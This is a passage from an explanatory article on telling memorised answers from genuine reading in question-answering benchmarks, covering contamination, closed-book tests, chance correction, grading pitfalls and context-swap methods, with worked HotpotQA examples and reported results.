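# Memorised answers or reading the text: context removal and question perturbation tests in question-answering benchmarks

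## What counts as a memorised answer

Question-answering benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Researchers use them to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In many benchmarks, each question comes with a document, from a few paragraphs to a whole book. The model receives the document and question together, and a grader compares its reply with the reference answer. The score is the share of correct replies, and people tend to treat it as a measure of how well the model reads.

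Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts an enormous amount of text well. The weights end up storing a good deal of factual content. Parametric memory is whatever the model can produce from its weights without anyone supplying it in the prompt. If the weights already store the answer to a question, the model may not need the document.

In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) write a benchmark entry, or item, as a triple (C, q, a*), where C is the context (the document or passages), q is the question and a* is the reference answer. A model L answers correctly when L(q, C) = a*. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) describes a benchmark score as a claim about capability, and for these benchmarks the claim is that the model got a* from C. The equation doesn't establish this, because it records only the model's answer and not its source.

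How much weight the inference can bear depends on how often the model would have been right anyway. Suppose a model takes its answer from the document on a share r of the items and is always right when it does. On the rest it ignores the document and is right at some rate g. The score is then r + (1 − r)g, and the share of correct answers that came from the document is r / (r + (1 − r)g). Set r to one half. If g is 5%, the score is 52.5% and about 95% of the correct answers came from the document. If g is 50%, the score rises to 75% and only two thirds of them did. The model with the better memory looks like the better reader, although both read exactly as much. (This is a cartoon. A real model can hold the answer in memory and use the document as well.)

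### One question and the ways to get it right

HotpotQA is a benchmark of about 113,000 items that Yang, Qi and colleagues built from Wikipedia to test reasoning over more than one document (*HotpotQA*, 2018). For most items, they showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two articles joined by a hyperlink and had them write a question that needs both. The entity that links the two paragraphs is called the bridge entity. In the version discussed here, the model receives these two "gold" paragraphs shuffled together with eight distractor paragraphs, which a search program picked for their similarity to the question.

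Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) print one such item in full in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. The question, lightly reworded, is "What is the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako ..." The reference answer is "pygmy chimpanzee". One gold paragraph describes the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which dates from 1991 and protects bonobo habitat. The other describes the bonobo and gives its former name. Most of the distractors concern other reserves and islands with French names.

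The model is meant to answer by reading the text, matching the French name in the question to the Lomako Forest Reserve, finding that the animal is the bonobo, and taking the old name from the bonobo paragraph.

The model could also recall the leaked item. HotpotQA is public, and Min and colleagues reproduce the question, the answer and all ten paragraphs in an appendix, so a model trained on scientific papers could have learned this item without seeing the benchmark's own files. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for very large text collections, distinguishes three kinds of leak: the question and answer both appear as in the benchmark, the question appears and the answer follows in ordinary prose, or only the question appears. The third kind would not give the model the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee".

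A model doesn't need a leak to answer from memory, because both facts are in Wikipedia and the bonobo's old name appears in many other places. It can recall both facts and join them, or it can read that the reserve protects bonobos and recall the old name. In the second case the model has done only half of the reading, but its answer looks normal to the grader.

A model could also reach the right answer by reasoning from general knowledge, without the document or any stored fact about this reserve. "Lomako Yokokala" looks Congolese, and a reserve dedicated to one animal probably protects a famous one. Among the obvious Congolese candidates (gorilla, okapi, bonobo), only the bonobo has a well-known former name.

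A model can also answer correctly by using an artifact, an unintended pattern in a dataset that lets it answer without doing the task. Min and colleagues point out that only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model that looks for an animal with a former name will find the bonobo without using the information about the reserve. Another of their examples asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs has a government position, so the information about the film is hardly needed. This route uses C and involves no memory of the answer, but it still isn't the two-step reading that Yang and colleagues wanted to require.

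A guess is very unlikely to be right on the Lomako question, because there are so many possible answers. Guessing works much better on other HotpotQA questions, such as yes/no comparisons like "are these two bands from the same country?", where a random guess is right about half the time.

Memory can also help a model without supplying the answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) separates two hypotheses. The Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis is that models skip the intermediate steps and recall a stored answer. The broader "memorization bias" hypothesis is only that familiar content makes a model better at reasoning over a text. For example, a model trained on plenty of text about bonobos might handle a paragraph about them more reliably than a paragraph about an invented ape, while still taking every fact from the page.

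### The leaked item, the known facts, and what the model uses

Someone who says a model "just memorised" the Lomako answer could mean that the benchmark leaked into the training data, that the model already knew about bonobos, or that the model ignored the document. People confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

Contamination, in the narrow sense, is the presence of benchmark items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Anyone with that data could search it for the Lomako question without running the model, but for most commercial models, nobody outside the company has the data.

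Knowledge of the source facts is a property of the model, wherever the facts came from. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify exposure by whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. If the item itself reached the training data, even as a paraphrase or a translation, privacy would have prevented the exposure, and they call this direct contamination. If the source text reached it, such as the Wikipedia article on the bonobo, privacy would not have helped, and they call this derivative contamination. Even a secret benchmark written from Wikipedia has this second problem from the day it is finished. Braun likewise counts exposure to the source document as one kind of contamination. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, uses the term more narrowly. Its web search flags an item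 only when the question itself appears online, not when a page merely contains the relevant knowledge. The disagreement is mostly about what to call contamination, but the narrower usage has the advantage of separating two problems with different remedies.

Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets the model reach its score through something other than the capability the score is claimed to show. Remembering the bonobo's old name is a problem in HotpotQA because people use the benchmark to measure reading and reasoning over text. In a natural history quiz, that knowledge would be what the test is meant to measure.

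Memorising a fact also doesn't require storing any particular sentence. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorisation, where the model reproduces a stretch of training text exactly, from factual memorisation, where it reproduces the content in different words. It tests for verbatim memorisation by giving the model the first part of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. It tests for factual memorisation by asking about facts that appeared only in training documents. It reports that models very often learn facts from documents they cannot recite. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in large language models, had already listed verbatim text and facts as separate kinds of memorisation. So a model that fails to recite the bonobo article may still be able to give the animal's former name.

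A "memorised answer" is best defined broadly, as one the model can give because it learned either the benchmark item or the underlying facts in training. A model that can answer from memory may still have taken its answer from the document when given one.

Use, the remaining matter, is a property of a single answer and doesn't follow from the other two. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a suppression effect in which the presence of a context, even an irrelevant one, can displace what a model knows. A model that correctly names the director of *The Dark Knight* when given only the question may abandon that answer when the prompt also includes a passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) consider a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital and cites a document confirming it. The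 output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already knew it and then found a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation.

Wallat and colleagues respond by counting a citation as faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. The same standard gives a workable meaning to "the model used the document": the answer would have been different if the relevant facts in C had been different. Inspecting the original answer can't settle whether this is true, because the claim is about a run that didn't happen. Dependence on the document rules out pure recall, but it doesn't establish that the model took both steps. If we put a different former name in the bonobo paragraph, a model exploiting the artifact will change its answer just as a careful reader would.

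### Storing an item and exploiting it

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, distinguished between a model having an answer and using it, and measured both. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled examples from classification tasks. One task was SST-5, in which each sentence has one of five sentiment labels. They included a random half of the test examples in the training mix ("seen") and left out the other half ("unseen"). Because the split was random, a difference in results between the halves suggests that exposure had an effect.

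To measure storing, they gave the trained model a sentence with its label masked and checked whether it ranked the correct label first:

mem = label-filling accuracy on seen examples − label-filling accuracy on unseen examples

They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the task's own training set, and measured exploitation on the task itself:

expl = task accuracy on seen examples − task accuracy on unseen examples

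Mem can be higher or lower than expl. With 600 million tokens of Wikipedia in the training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the smaller version of BERT showed a mem of 15% on SST-5 and an expl below 1%, so the labels it could retrieve barely improved its score. When the contaminated examples came in the first third of training, expl reached up to 17% and exceeded mem. Magar and Schwartz suggest that the model then held "implicit" memories that the fill-in test failed to draw out, which would make mem only a lower bound on what training stored.

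These models are small by current standards, and the items are single labelled sentences with no accompanying document from which to take the answer. We can probably infer little from the effect sizes about a modern model facing ten paragraphs on nature reserves. The logical point carries over well enough, since a model might complete the Lomako question with "pygmy chimpanzee" when it sees the question alone, yet take the answer from the bonobo paragraph when given it. Singh (2026) restates the distinction for current models in *LeakScale*: whether an item was in the training data and how far its presence changed the score must be inferred separately, and finding the item in the data settles only the first.

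### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose somewhat different working definitions in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. They define memorisation as the capacity to reproduce a previously observed token sequence almost exactly, which typically works only while the prompt stays close to the original. Comprehension is having factual associations that still yield the right answer under paraphrase and minor changes. Reasoning is a search that connects the concepts in the input to those in the answer through a chain of intermediate concepts, with the steps and stopping point depending on the problem.

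Nwadike and colleagues use "comprehension" differently from the benchmark literature, where reading comprehension means understanding a supplied passage. In their sense, a model that has never seen the passage can comprehend, provided the association is robust.

Two models might both answer the Lomako question correctly. The first answers "pygmy chimpanzee" only when the question uses HotpotQA's own wording, including the French name, and fails when asked simply for the bonobo's former name. That looks like memorisation of the benchmark item. The second also answers the simple question, in several phrasings, and replies "bonobo" when asked which ape used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. The reversed question is a fairly demanding check because models often answer a question about a relation in one direction and fail in the other, a problem known as the reversal curse. Success in both directions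 suggests that the model holds a fact about apes, which it could have learned from an encyclopedia. Both models have a memorised answer in the broad sense, but only the first model's behaviour is evidence that the benchmark leaked.

The definitions also distinguish two kinds of leak. In dataset contamination, the training data includes the test items themselves, which can reduce the test to memorisation. In task contamination, the training data includes the benchmark's training examples. This is milder, but a model that has seen thousands of questions of one type may be able to answer the next just by completing the pattern. HotpotQA has about 90,000 training questions, enough for a model to learn a habit such as "find the only animal".

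The three definitions don't distinguish reading from remembering. The model that worked its way from a Congolese-sounding name to the bonobo was reasoning by Nwadike and colleagues' definition, but it didn't need the document. A benchmark for reasoning over documents therefore involves two claims, that the model took the steps and that the facts came from C, and either can be false while the other is true.

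A model can give the same answer whether it memorised it or read it in the text, so researchers try to tell which happened by altering the item and running the model again. Some tests ask the original question without the document. Others keep the document but reword the question, or change it so that the original answer is wrong. A third group rewrites the facts in the document so that they contradict information from the model's training or concern people and places that don't exist.

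## Removing the context

The simplest test is to ask the question without the document. A model that still gives the reference answer didn't need the document.

This idea predates chatbots. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, noticed that papers on reading benchmarks often didn't report how well a model could do without using the passage, so they tested this on five benchmarks. The neural networks of the time learned each task from the benchmark's own training examples and needed a passage as input, so Kaushik and Lipton trained a "question-only" model on a copy of each dataset with randomised passages. Where a network had to pick its answer out of the passage, they scattered the candidate answers through random gibberish.

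In the Children's Book Test, networks answered more than half of the questions correctly without the story. Each passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, and the question is the 21st sentence with one word missing and ten words to choose from. When the missing word was a verb, one type of network scored 52.5% with the story and 55.7% without it. For prepositions, it scored 55.2% with the story and 56.9% without it. This isn't very surprising, since a reader can often fill in a missing preposition from the sentence alone. Names and common nouns depended more on the story. Without it, a stronger network fell from 74.9% to 50.6% on names and from 70.7% to 54.0% on common nouns, though both scores were still far above the 10% that random picking would give.

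SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about short passages, looked much better. The full model matched the reference answer exactly on 70.7% of questions and the question-only model on 0.6%. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually carefully designed, but some of the drop between the two models comes from the answer format. The network could answer only by selecting a stretch of the passage, so in the corrupted version it had to find the right words among gibberish and answers to other questions. A system that can write its own answer doesn't have this problem.

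The modern test takes less computation because researchers don't retrain the model. They ask the same trained model the same question without the document. The test also measures something different. A question-only model from 2018 had learned mainly which answers go with which questions in the benchmark's training set, so its score mostly reflected artifacts. A current language model can use those patterns too, but it can also draw on everything it learned from the web.

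### How researchers run the test now

To remove the context from the Lomako question, the tester deletes all ten paragraphs and leaves the question unchanged. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the answer options also stay. The tester also has to turn off web search, or the model can look up the missing facts. For *MGAL*, a benchmark of long United Nations reports, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) disabled browsing and other tools in all models that had them.

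The instructions must also change, because "answer using the passages below" makes no sense once the passages are removed. The new prompt might instruct the model to answer from its own knowledge, to guess if unsure, or to reply "I don't know" when it has no answer. The same grader then compares the reply with the reference answer. In the earlier notation, the condition is now L(q) = a*, without C, and closed-book accuracy is the share of items that meet it.

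Removing the context tests memory only if the question makes sense by itself. Nobody can answer "What is the title of this document?" without the document, so failing to answer it is not evidence about memory. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF files, and the question writers had guidelines to avoid this kind of wording.

Most studies then put the two accuracies side by side. Comparing the runs item by item reveals more. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, asked small open models questions such as which disease a drug treats, once closed-book and once with a page of text, and computed a "page effect" for each question:

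page effect = y(page) − y(closed)

Here y is 1 if a given outcome, such as a correct answer, occurred in that run, and 0 if it didn't. For correct answers, the effect is +1 when the model was right only with the page, −1 when it was right only without the page, and 0 when the page made no difference. The average page effect is the difference between the two accuracies, so it can be small even when there are many +1s and nearly as many −1s. For example, one model correctly named the specific disease lovastatin treats without the page, but switched to a related disease when given a page that mentioned only the broader family, hyperlipidemia.

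### Questions with free-form answers

Fang and colleagues ran the test on nine models from 2024 and 2025, using three benchmarks that require combining facts from several documents: HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue. The table gives the scores of four of these models without and with the documents.

| Model | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.51 |
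| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 / 0.72 | 0.39 / 0.72 | 0.17 / 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.30 / 0.67 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.13 / 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 / 0.49 | 0.26 / 0.60 | 0.09 / 0.23 |

GPT-4o answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions with nothing to read. Closed-book accuracy is a natural estimate of g in the earlier formula, the rate at which a model is right when it ignores the document. With a score of 0.69 and g at 0.41, r comes to (0.69 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.47. On that cartoon, GPT-4o took a little over two thirds of its correct answers from the documents. (Whether a model really ignores the document on questions it could answer without one is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

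Fang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower closed-book scores on MuSiQue. It is newer than HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, so it had less time to get into training data, and its designers built each question by chaining simple questions tightly together. Some of the gap is probably because MuSiQue is harder in general. GPT-4o's closed-book score is 53% of its score with the documents on MuSiQue, compared with 49% on 2WikiMQA and 59% on HotpotQA, so MuSiQue doesn't stand out by this measure. It does for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, whose ratios on MuSiQue are around 30%, well below their ratios on the other two datasets.

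A newer model, gpt-5-mini, did much better on HotpotQA without the text. *From Crawled to Published* (Chen, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that lets AI agents retrieve text directly from publishers, and includes a closed-book check of how much of the system's success came from the model's memory. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the model answered 67% correctly with no text, and retrieved passages raised this by only 19 points, to 86%. On BrowseComp+, a set of long puzzle questions whose clues are spread over many web pages, its closed-book accuracy was close to zero.

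To test models on facts they could not have memorised, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) commissioned about 18,000 documents for *REPLIQA* describing imaginary people, places and events, with five questions on each. They compared the results with TriviaQA, a 2017 benchmark of real trivia questions with documents from Wikipedia and the web. When they removed the documents, scores on TriviaQA barely fell, and OpenAI's GPT scored slightly higher, probably because the documents had contained distracting material. On REPLIQA, every model they tried scored poorly without the documents. So the test does produce low scores when the facts are new, and a benchmark on which scores barely change without the documents is a poor measure of reading.

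Both halves of that comparison are becoming outdated. Monteiro and colleagues found that larger models were consistently better than smaller ones in the same family at TriviaQA without documents, so today's models probably score higher still. The invented documents are also public now. The last batch was scheduled for release in June 2025, and a model trained since then could have learned them.

### Multiple choice and the correction for chance

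A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose that it knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, where a random pick is right with probability c. Its accuracy is then

acc = k + (1 − k)c

and solving for k gives

k = (acc − c) / (1 − c)

For a closed-book accuracy of 30% on four options, k = (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.067. A score of 30% therefore fits a model that knows about 7% of the answers. (This is the formula from the previous section again, with knowing in place of reading and lucky picks in place of memory.)

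Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) collected 503 four-option questions for *LongBench v2*, on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including novels, financial reports and code. When they tested five models without the texts, most scored between 25% and 30%, which the paper describes as comparable to random guessing. Li and colleagues ran the same check on the part of their benchmark where a single paragraph holds the answer. Average accuracy across 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, was 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. They didn't correct for chance, but their prompt offers four options, so the same formula applies.

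| Model | With document | Without | k with document | k without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Bai and colleagues) | 50.1% | 33.1% | 33% | 11% |
| GLM-4-Plus (Bai and colleagues) | 44.3% | 27.6% | 26% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Bai and colleagues) | 39.4% | 30.0% | 19% | 7% |
| GLM-4-9B (Bai and colleagues) | 30.2% | 26.2% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Bai and colleagues) | 30.0% | 25.8% | 7% | 1% |
| Average of 12 models (Li and colleagues) | 73% | 31% | 64% | 8% |

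For the United Nations reports, the correction lowers the share of their score that the models seem to get without reading from 42% (0.31 out of 0.73) to about 12%. The individual answers fit the lower figure. Without the report, a model correctly gave 2030 as the target year for malaria goals, which is a well-known public fact. It also answered 2030 when asked when a certain strategic guidance initiative began, probably because of the UN's 2030 Agenda, but the report gives 2016.

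The correction is less reassuring for GPT-4o on LongBench v2, where chance is 25%. The model scored 33.1% closed-book and 50.1% with the documents, so about a third of what it achieved above chance was available without reading. Guessing on all 503 questions would score within about 4 points of 25% in 95% of cases, and 33.1% is well outside that range. The excess was largest on questions about single documents, where GPT-4o scored 40.0% without the text. Bai and colleagues think that models had probably seen some of the documents, novels and code in training.

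The way LongBench v2 was built also keeps these scores down. If three fast language models all answered a draft question correctly when given the document, the question's writer had to make it harder. A question that all three could answer from memory would usually have failed this check.

Several things can make k misleading. It is based on the assumption that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but partial knowledge is common. A model that could rule out one wrong option on every question and picked randomly among the other three would score 33%, almost exactly GPT-4o's score, without knowing any answer for certain.

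The right value of c isn't always obvious either. In LongBench v2 the correct option is C about 30% of the time and A only 19%, so a model that always chose C would match Qwen2.5-72B's score, while one that always chose A would fall well below the supposed chance level. Li and colleagues found that real models do favour some positions, picking early options too often in a task where they had to put missing sentences back into a report.

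Finally, calculating k requires assuming that the model always picks an answer. Bai and colleagues' benchmark includes 33 questions on tables and other structured data, and random guessing would get about eight right. Without the data, GLM-4-Plus and Llama-3.1-8B each scored 6.1%, or two correct answers. Guessing is unlikely to produce a score that low, so the models were most likely refusing to answer or giving replies that the grader couldn't use. Bai and colleagues also publish a version of their main results that counts each such reply as a quarter of a point. Their closed-book table doesn't seem to include this adjustment, so the 27.6% for GLM-4-Plus may well reflect some real knowledge and many refusals.

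### Whether the prompt allows guessing

Refusals matter even more with free-form answers, where the prompt can either require a guess or allow the model to decline. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* required six models to guess. The prompt said that they would not see the document and must always answer, picking randomly on yes/no questions and otherwise making their best guess "based on common patterns". On about 500 test questions, accuracy ranged from 9.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 15.2% for GPT-5, with an average of 11.2%.

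A forced guess can be right by luck, so another model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the correct guesses by type of question. Of GPT-5's 75 correct guesses, 19 were on yes/no questions and 15 on questions that named two options. The other 41 counted as memorised. Averaged over the six models, the guesses counted as memorised made up 5.1% of the test set.

The study also gives a higher figure of about 8%, which includes knowledge behind the yes/no and two-option answers, but this is probably an overestimate. It subtracts a chance contribution of 3% from the 11.2%. For all six models, that contribution works out as half of the correct guesses on these questions, when it should be half of the total number of questions. Someone who flips a coin on 60 yes/no questions will get about 30 right by luck, but halving the right answers would credit them with knowing 15.

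The 5.1% avoids this problem, but sorting by question type is a rough way to separate recall from luck. GPT-5 correctly answered that a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened in 1934, which is hard to explain except by memory. It also correctly expanded MOTCA, the initials of an Afghan ministry, as "Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation", but it might have guessed that from the initials without ever having seen the name. Sorting by type also leaves out yes/no questions whose answers the model had memorised.

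A prompt that discourages guessing produces lower scores, which can be just as hard to interpret. LOONG, one of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, includes questions asking which of several named companies had the highest value of some financial figure. These questions typically involve about three companies, so a random guess would be right roughly a third of the time, yet gpt-5-mini's closed-book accuracy on them was near zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't have been recalling the figures, which seems right. But guessing would have produced a much higher score, so the model must have declined to answer nearly every time. If the prompt had required a best guess, the score would probably have been around 30%, without any change in the model's knowledge.

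A prompt that forces a guess makes sense if the aim is to find every answer the model could produce without the document, since a model allowed to refuse may not give an answer it has partly memorised. The tester then has to correct for lucky guesses, which is easy with four options and much harder when the answer could be any year or name. If the tester allows refusals, the results should show them separately from wrong answers. Rayeed and colleagues did this by giving each question five candidate answers and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell", and reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals in separate columns.

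In their tests, a page that mentioned neither the answer nor its broader family raised the refusal rate by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Monteiro and colleagues, whose prompts let models reply "UNANSWERABLE", also found that models refused more often with a document than without one when their invented documents didn't answer the question. It seems that models are fairly likely to guess when they have nothing to read, and more likely to detect that the answer is missing when they are given a page without it. Removing the document therefore changes how often the model guesses as well as its access to the facts, and the difference between accuracy with and without the document mixes the two effects.

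Models also vary a lot in how often they decline to answer. On those same uninformative pages, Qwen2.5-7B declined 84% of the time and OLMo 2 declined 45%. A ranking of models by closed-book accuracy could therefore partly reflect how often each model guesses.

### How the grader matches answers

The grader can move the closed-book number too. Fang and colleagues report two standard scores. Exact match gives a reply 1 point if it is identical to the reference answer, usually after ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the reply's words that are in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that are in the reply:

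F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "pygmy chimpanzee" and the model outputs "The bonobo was formerly known as the pygmy chimpanzee". Without the articles, the output has seven words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/7 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.44, while exact match is 0.

The "exact match" column in Fang and colleagues' results isn't strict exact match, because its averages are often higher than the average F1 on the same replies. A reply that matches exactly has an F1 of 1, and F1 is never negative, so average exact match can't be higher than average F1. When given the documents, Phi-4 has an exact match of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.23 on 2WikiMQA, and Claude 3 Haiku has 0.60 and 0.36.

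The most likely explanation is that the grader accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. The bonobo sentence would then score 1, and wordy models would get a high "exact match" but a low F1, as they do in the table. The released code is worth checking before reusing these numbers, because the closed-book results carry the same label. GPT-4o's two scores on HotpotQA with the documents are nearly equal (0.69 and 0.67), so its replies were probably short and its 0.41 may be close to a true exact-match score, but the comparison between terse and wordy models is less reliable.

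Lenient matching is especially risky in a closed-book run. An unsure model may list several possibilities, and a grader that looks only for the reference answer will mark the list correct if it includes that answer. Yes/no questions, of which HotpotQA has many, pose a worse problem. If the grader searches for the reference answer as a string of letters, "I do not know" counts as correct whenever the reference answer is "no", because it contains those letters. There is no evidence that this happened in Fang and colleagues' study, but refusals are common when the document is missing, so it is worth ruling out.

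Monteiro and colleagues used recall alone, which has a similar weakness. One of their questions asks which incident in October 2023 drew attention to insider actions in security breaches at educational institutions, and the answer is "The ransomware attack on Greenfield University". A model that has never heard of this invented university might guess "a ransomware attack on a university". This guess contains four of the five reference words, ignoring articles, so its recall is 80%. Monteiro and colleagues note that a model can get some recall without giving any right answers, so a poor closed-book score on their benchmark may still overstate what the model knew.

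Differences in grading also make it hard to track closed-book accuracy over time. On HotpotQA, it rose from 41% for GPT-4o to 67% for gpt-5-mini. Some of that rise is probably due to more memorisation, but the two studies used different samples of questions and different scoring methods, and the second figure, based on only 100 questions, has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Measuring the trend properly would require running both models on the same questions with the same prompt and grader.

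## What a correct answer without the context proves

GPT-4o can answer 41% of HotpotQA's questions without the context, which could mean that much of its ordinary score comes from memory. Fang and colleagues likewise treat individual items as leaked when a model gives the reference answer without the context, because they take it as a sign that the model relies on internal knowledge.

The argument has three steps. First, the model answers correctly without the context, so it didn't need the context. Second, because it didn't need the context, it didn't use it when it was provided. Third, because it didn't use the context, its score reflects memory.

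Barring lucky guesses and lenient grading, a correct answer without the context is nearly enough to show that the model didn't need it. The rest of the argument is much weaker, because it depends on what the model did when it had the context, and a closed-book run only shows what the model can do without it.

### Models that could ignore the context

Researchers met this problem earlier in natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The premise corresponds to the document in question answering. By 2018, several groups had found that models trained on the hypotheses alone did far better than chance, partly because crowd workers favoured certain words, such as "no" and "sleeping", when writing false hypotheses. Many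 people then dismissed the scores of models trained on full pairs because they assumed those models used the same cues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that assumption in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on hypotheses alone and another on full pairs from SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 pairs based on image captions. The hypothesis-only model scored 70% and the full model 91%. They then took test items that a simple model had answered correctly and rewrote each premise by hand so that the right label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise contradicted it, because the girl was walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

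A model that ignored the premise would give the same label before and after the edit, so it would fail the edited version of every item it first got right. The full model gave the new label on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items. It did about as well on 300 items from a related task, where the model judges whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. It did worse on pairs edited from neutral to entailment, getting only 42% right. A model that only counts words and short phrases scored 16% and 24% on the two sets, so the edits didn't simply introduce an easy word cue.

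Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that success on partial input shows only that a full-input model might be ignoring the context. They compare the model to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat without the context, but may well do the task properly when it is available.

Some of the study's 600 items may not have been solvable from the hypothesis alone, because the simple model that qualified an item for editing could be either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a word-counting model that saw both sentences. The hypothesis-only model was also a separate network from the full one, a problem that modern closed-book tests avoid. But a model that knows the bonobo's former name can still read it from the passage when the passage is provided.

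### Swapping the document instead of deleting it

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) considered and rejected testing the same model with part of its input missing, in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. A model trained on complete pairs has never seen one without its premise. If it gives the same answer when the premise is removed, the result doesn't show whether it was ignoring premises all along or is just behaving oddly on an unfamiliar kind of input.

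This objection is weaker for chatbots, which receive bare questions all the time. But a bare question prompts a chatbot to recall something, while ten attached paragraphs prompt it to search the text, so its behaviour in one situation is a fairly poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

Elazar and colleagues propose a context swap, in which the model gets the question with a document from another item. Write the input as (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the premise or passage and x₂ is the hypothesis or question, and let M be the model's answer. The tester replaces x₁ with a randomly chosen x₁′ from the same dataset and counts how often the answer changes:

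attentiveness = share of items with M(x₁′, x₂) ≠ M(x₁, x₂), among items where M(x₁, x₂) is not the default answer

The default answer is the correct one for an unrelated pair, which is "neutral" in NLI and "no answer" in reading comprehension. The metric excludes items where the model already gave the default answer for the original pair, because a model that uses the text would give the same answer after the replacement. Elazar and colleagues drew five replacements for each remaining item and averaged the results.

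All of this depends on random pairs being unrelated. In a hand check of 50 swapped pairs from each of ten datasets, the original answer was wrong for the swapped pair in 92% to 100% of cases. SNLI was also tried, but dropped because the assumption held for only 70% of pairs. Its captions describe the same few kinds of subject, such as men, women and dogs, and its annotators treated "a man" in one sentence and "the person" in the other as the same individual whenever they reasonably could. Two random captions therefore often contradict each other. The same check is probably worth running before a swap on HotpotQA, since a paragraph from another item could contain the answer, especially for yes/no questions.

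The results were more mixed than Srikanth and Rudinger's. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, twelve fine-tuned models changed their answers 98% to 99.5% of the time. On MNLI, another NLI dataset, the range was 47% to 82%, so some models kept their answer for about half of the irrelevant premises. High scores on partial input didn't predict which models would do this. The reading-comprehension datasets had some of the highest partial-input scores, yet models trained on them were among the most attentive. (The question-only scores there are hard to interpret, because the paper describes models picking answers out of random passages, which would rarely contain them.)

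Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs, labelled neutral, to the training data of the model T5-large. Its attentiveness on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. So two models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they depend on the premise.

GPT-3, by contrast, changed its answer on 93% of swapped MNLI pairs with no worked examples in the prompt, but on only 62% with three sets of examples, although its accuracy had improved. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the dataset's labels, which would explain its high accuracy on the original pairs and its unchanged answers on the swapped ones. This explanation seems incomplete, because the weights were the same with and without the examples, so the examples would have to have triggered recall of the memorised labels.

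High attentiveness doesn't prove careful reading either. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that only checks whether the two texts share words would do very well, since randomly paired texts share few words.

### What a chatbot should do with the wrong document

If a chatbot gets the Lomako question with ten paragraphs about rock bands swapped in and still answers "pygmy chimpanzee", the answer must have come from somewhere other than those paragraphs. It may still be the most helpful reply, and whether the chatbot should give it depends on the instructions.

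In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by replacing a question's context with the context for another question. Each context was a list of 50 facts from Wikidata, a public database. When the prompt told models to use only the provided facts, average F1 fell from 0.579 with the right facts to 0.005 with the wrong ones. Taken alone, this drop suggests that the models relied almost entirely on the context. When the prompt also let them use their own knowledge, F1 with the wrong facts was 0.231. It was 0.551 on questions that a model could already answer unaided and 0.006 on the others.

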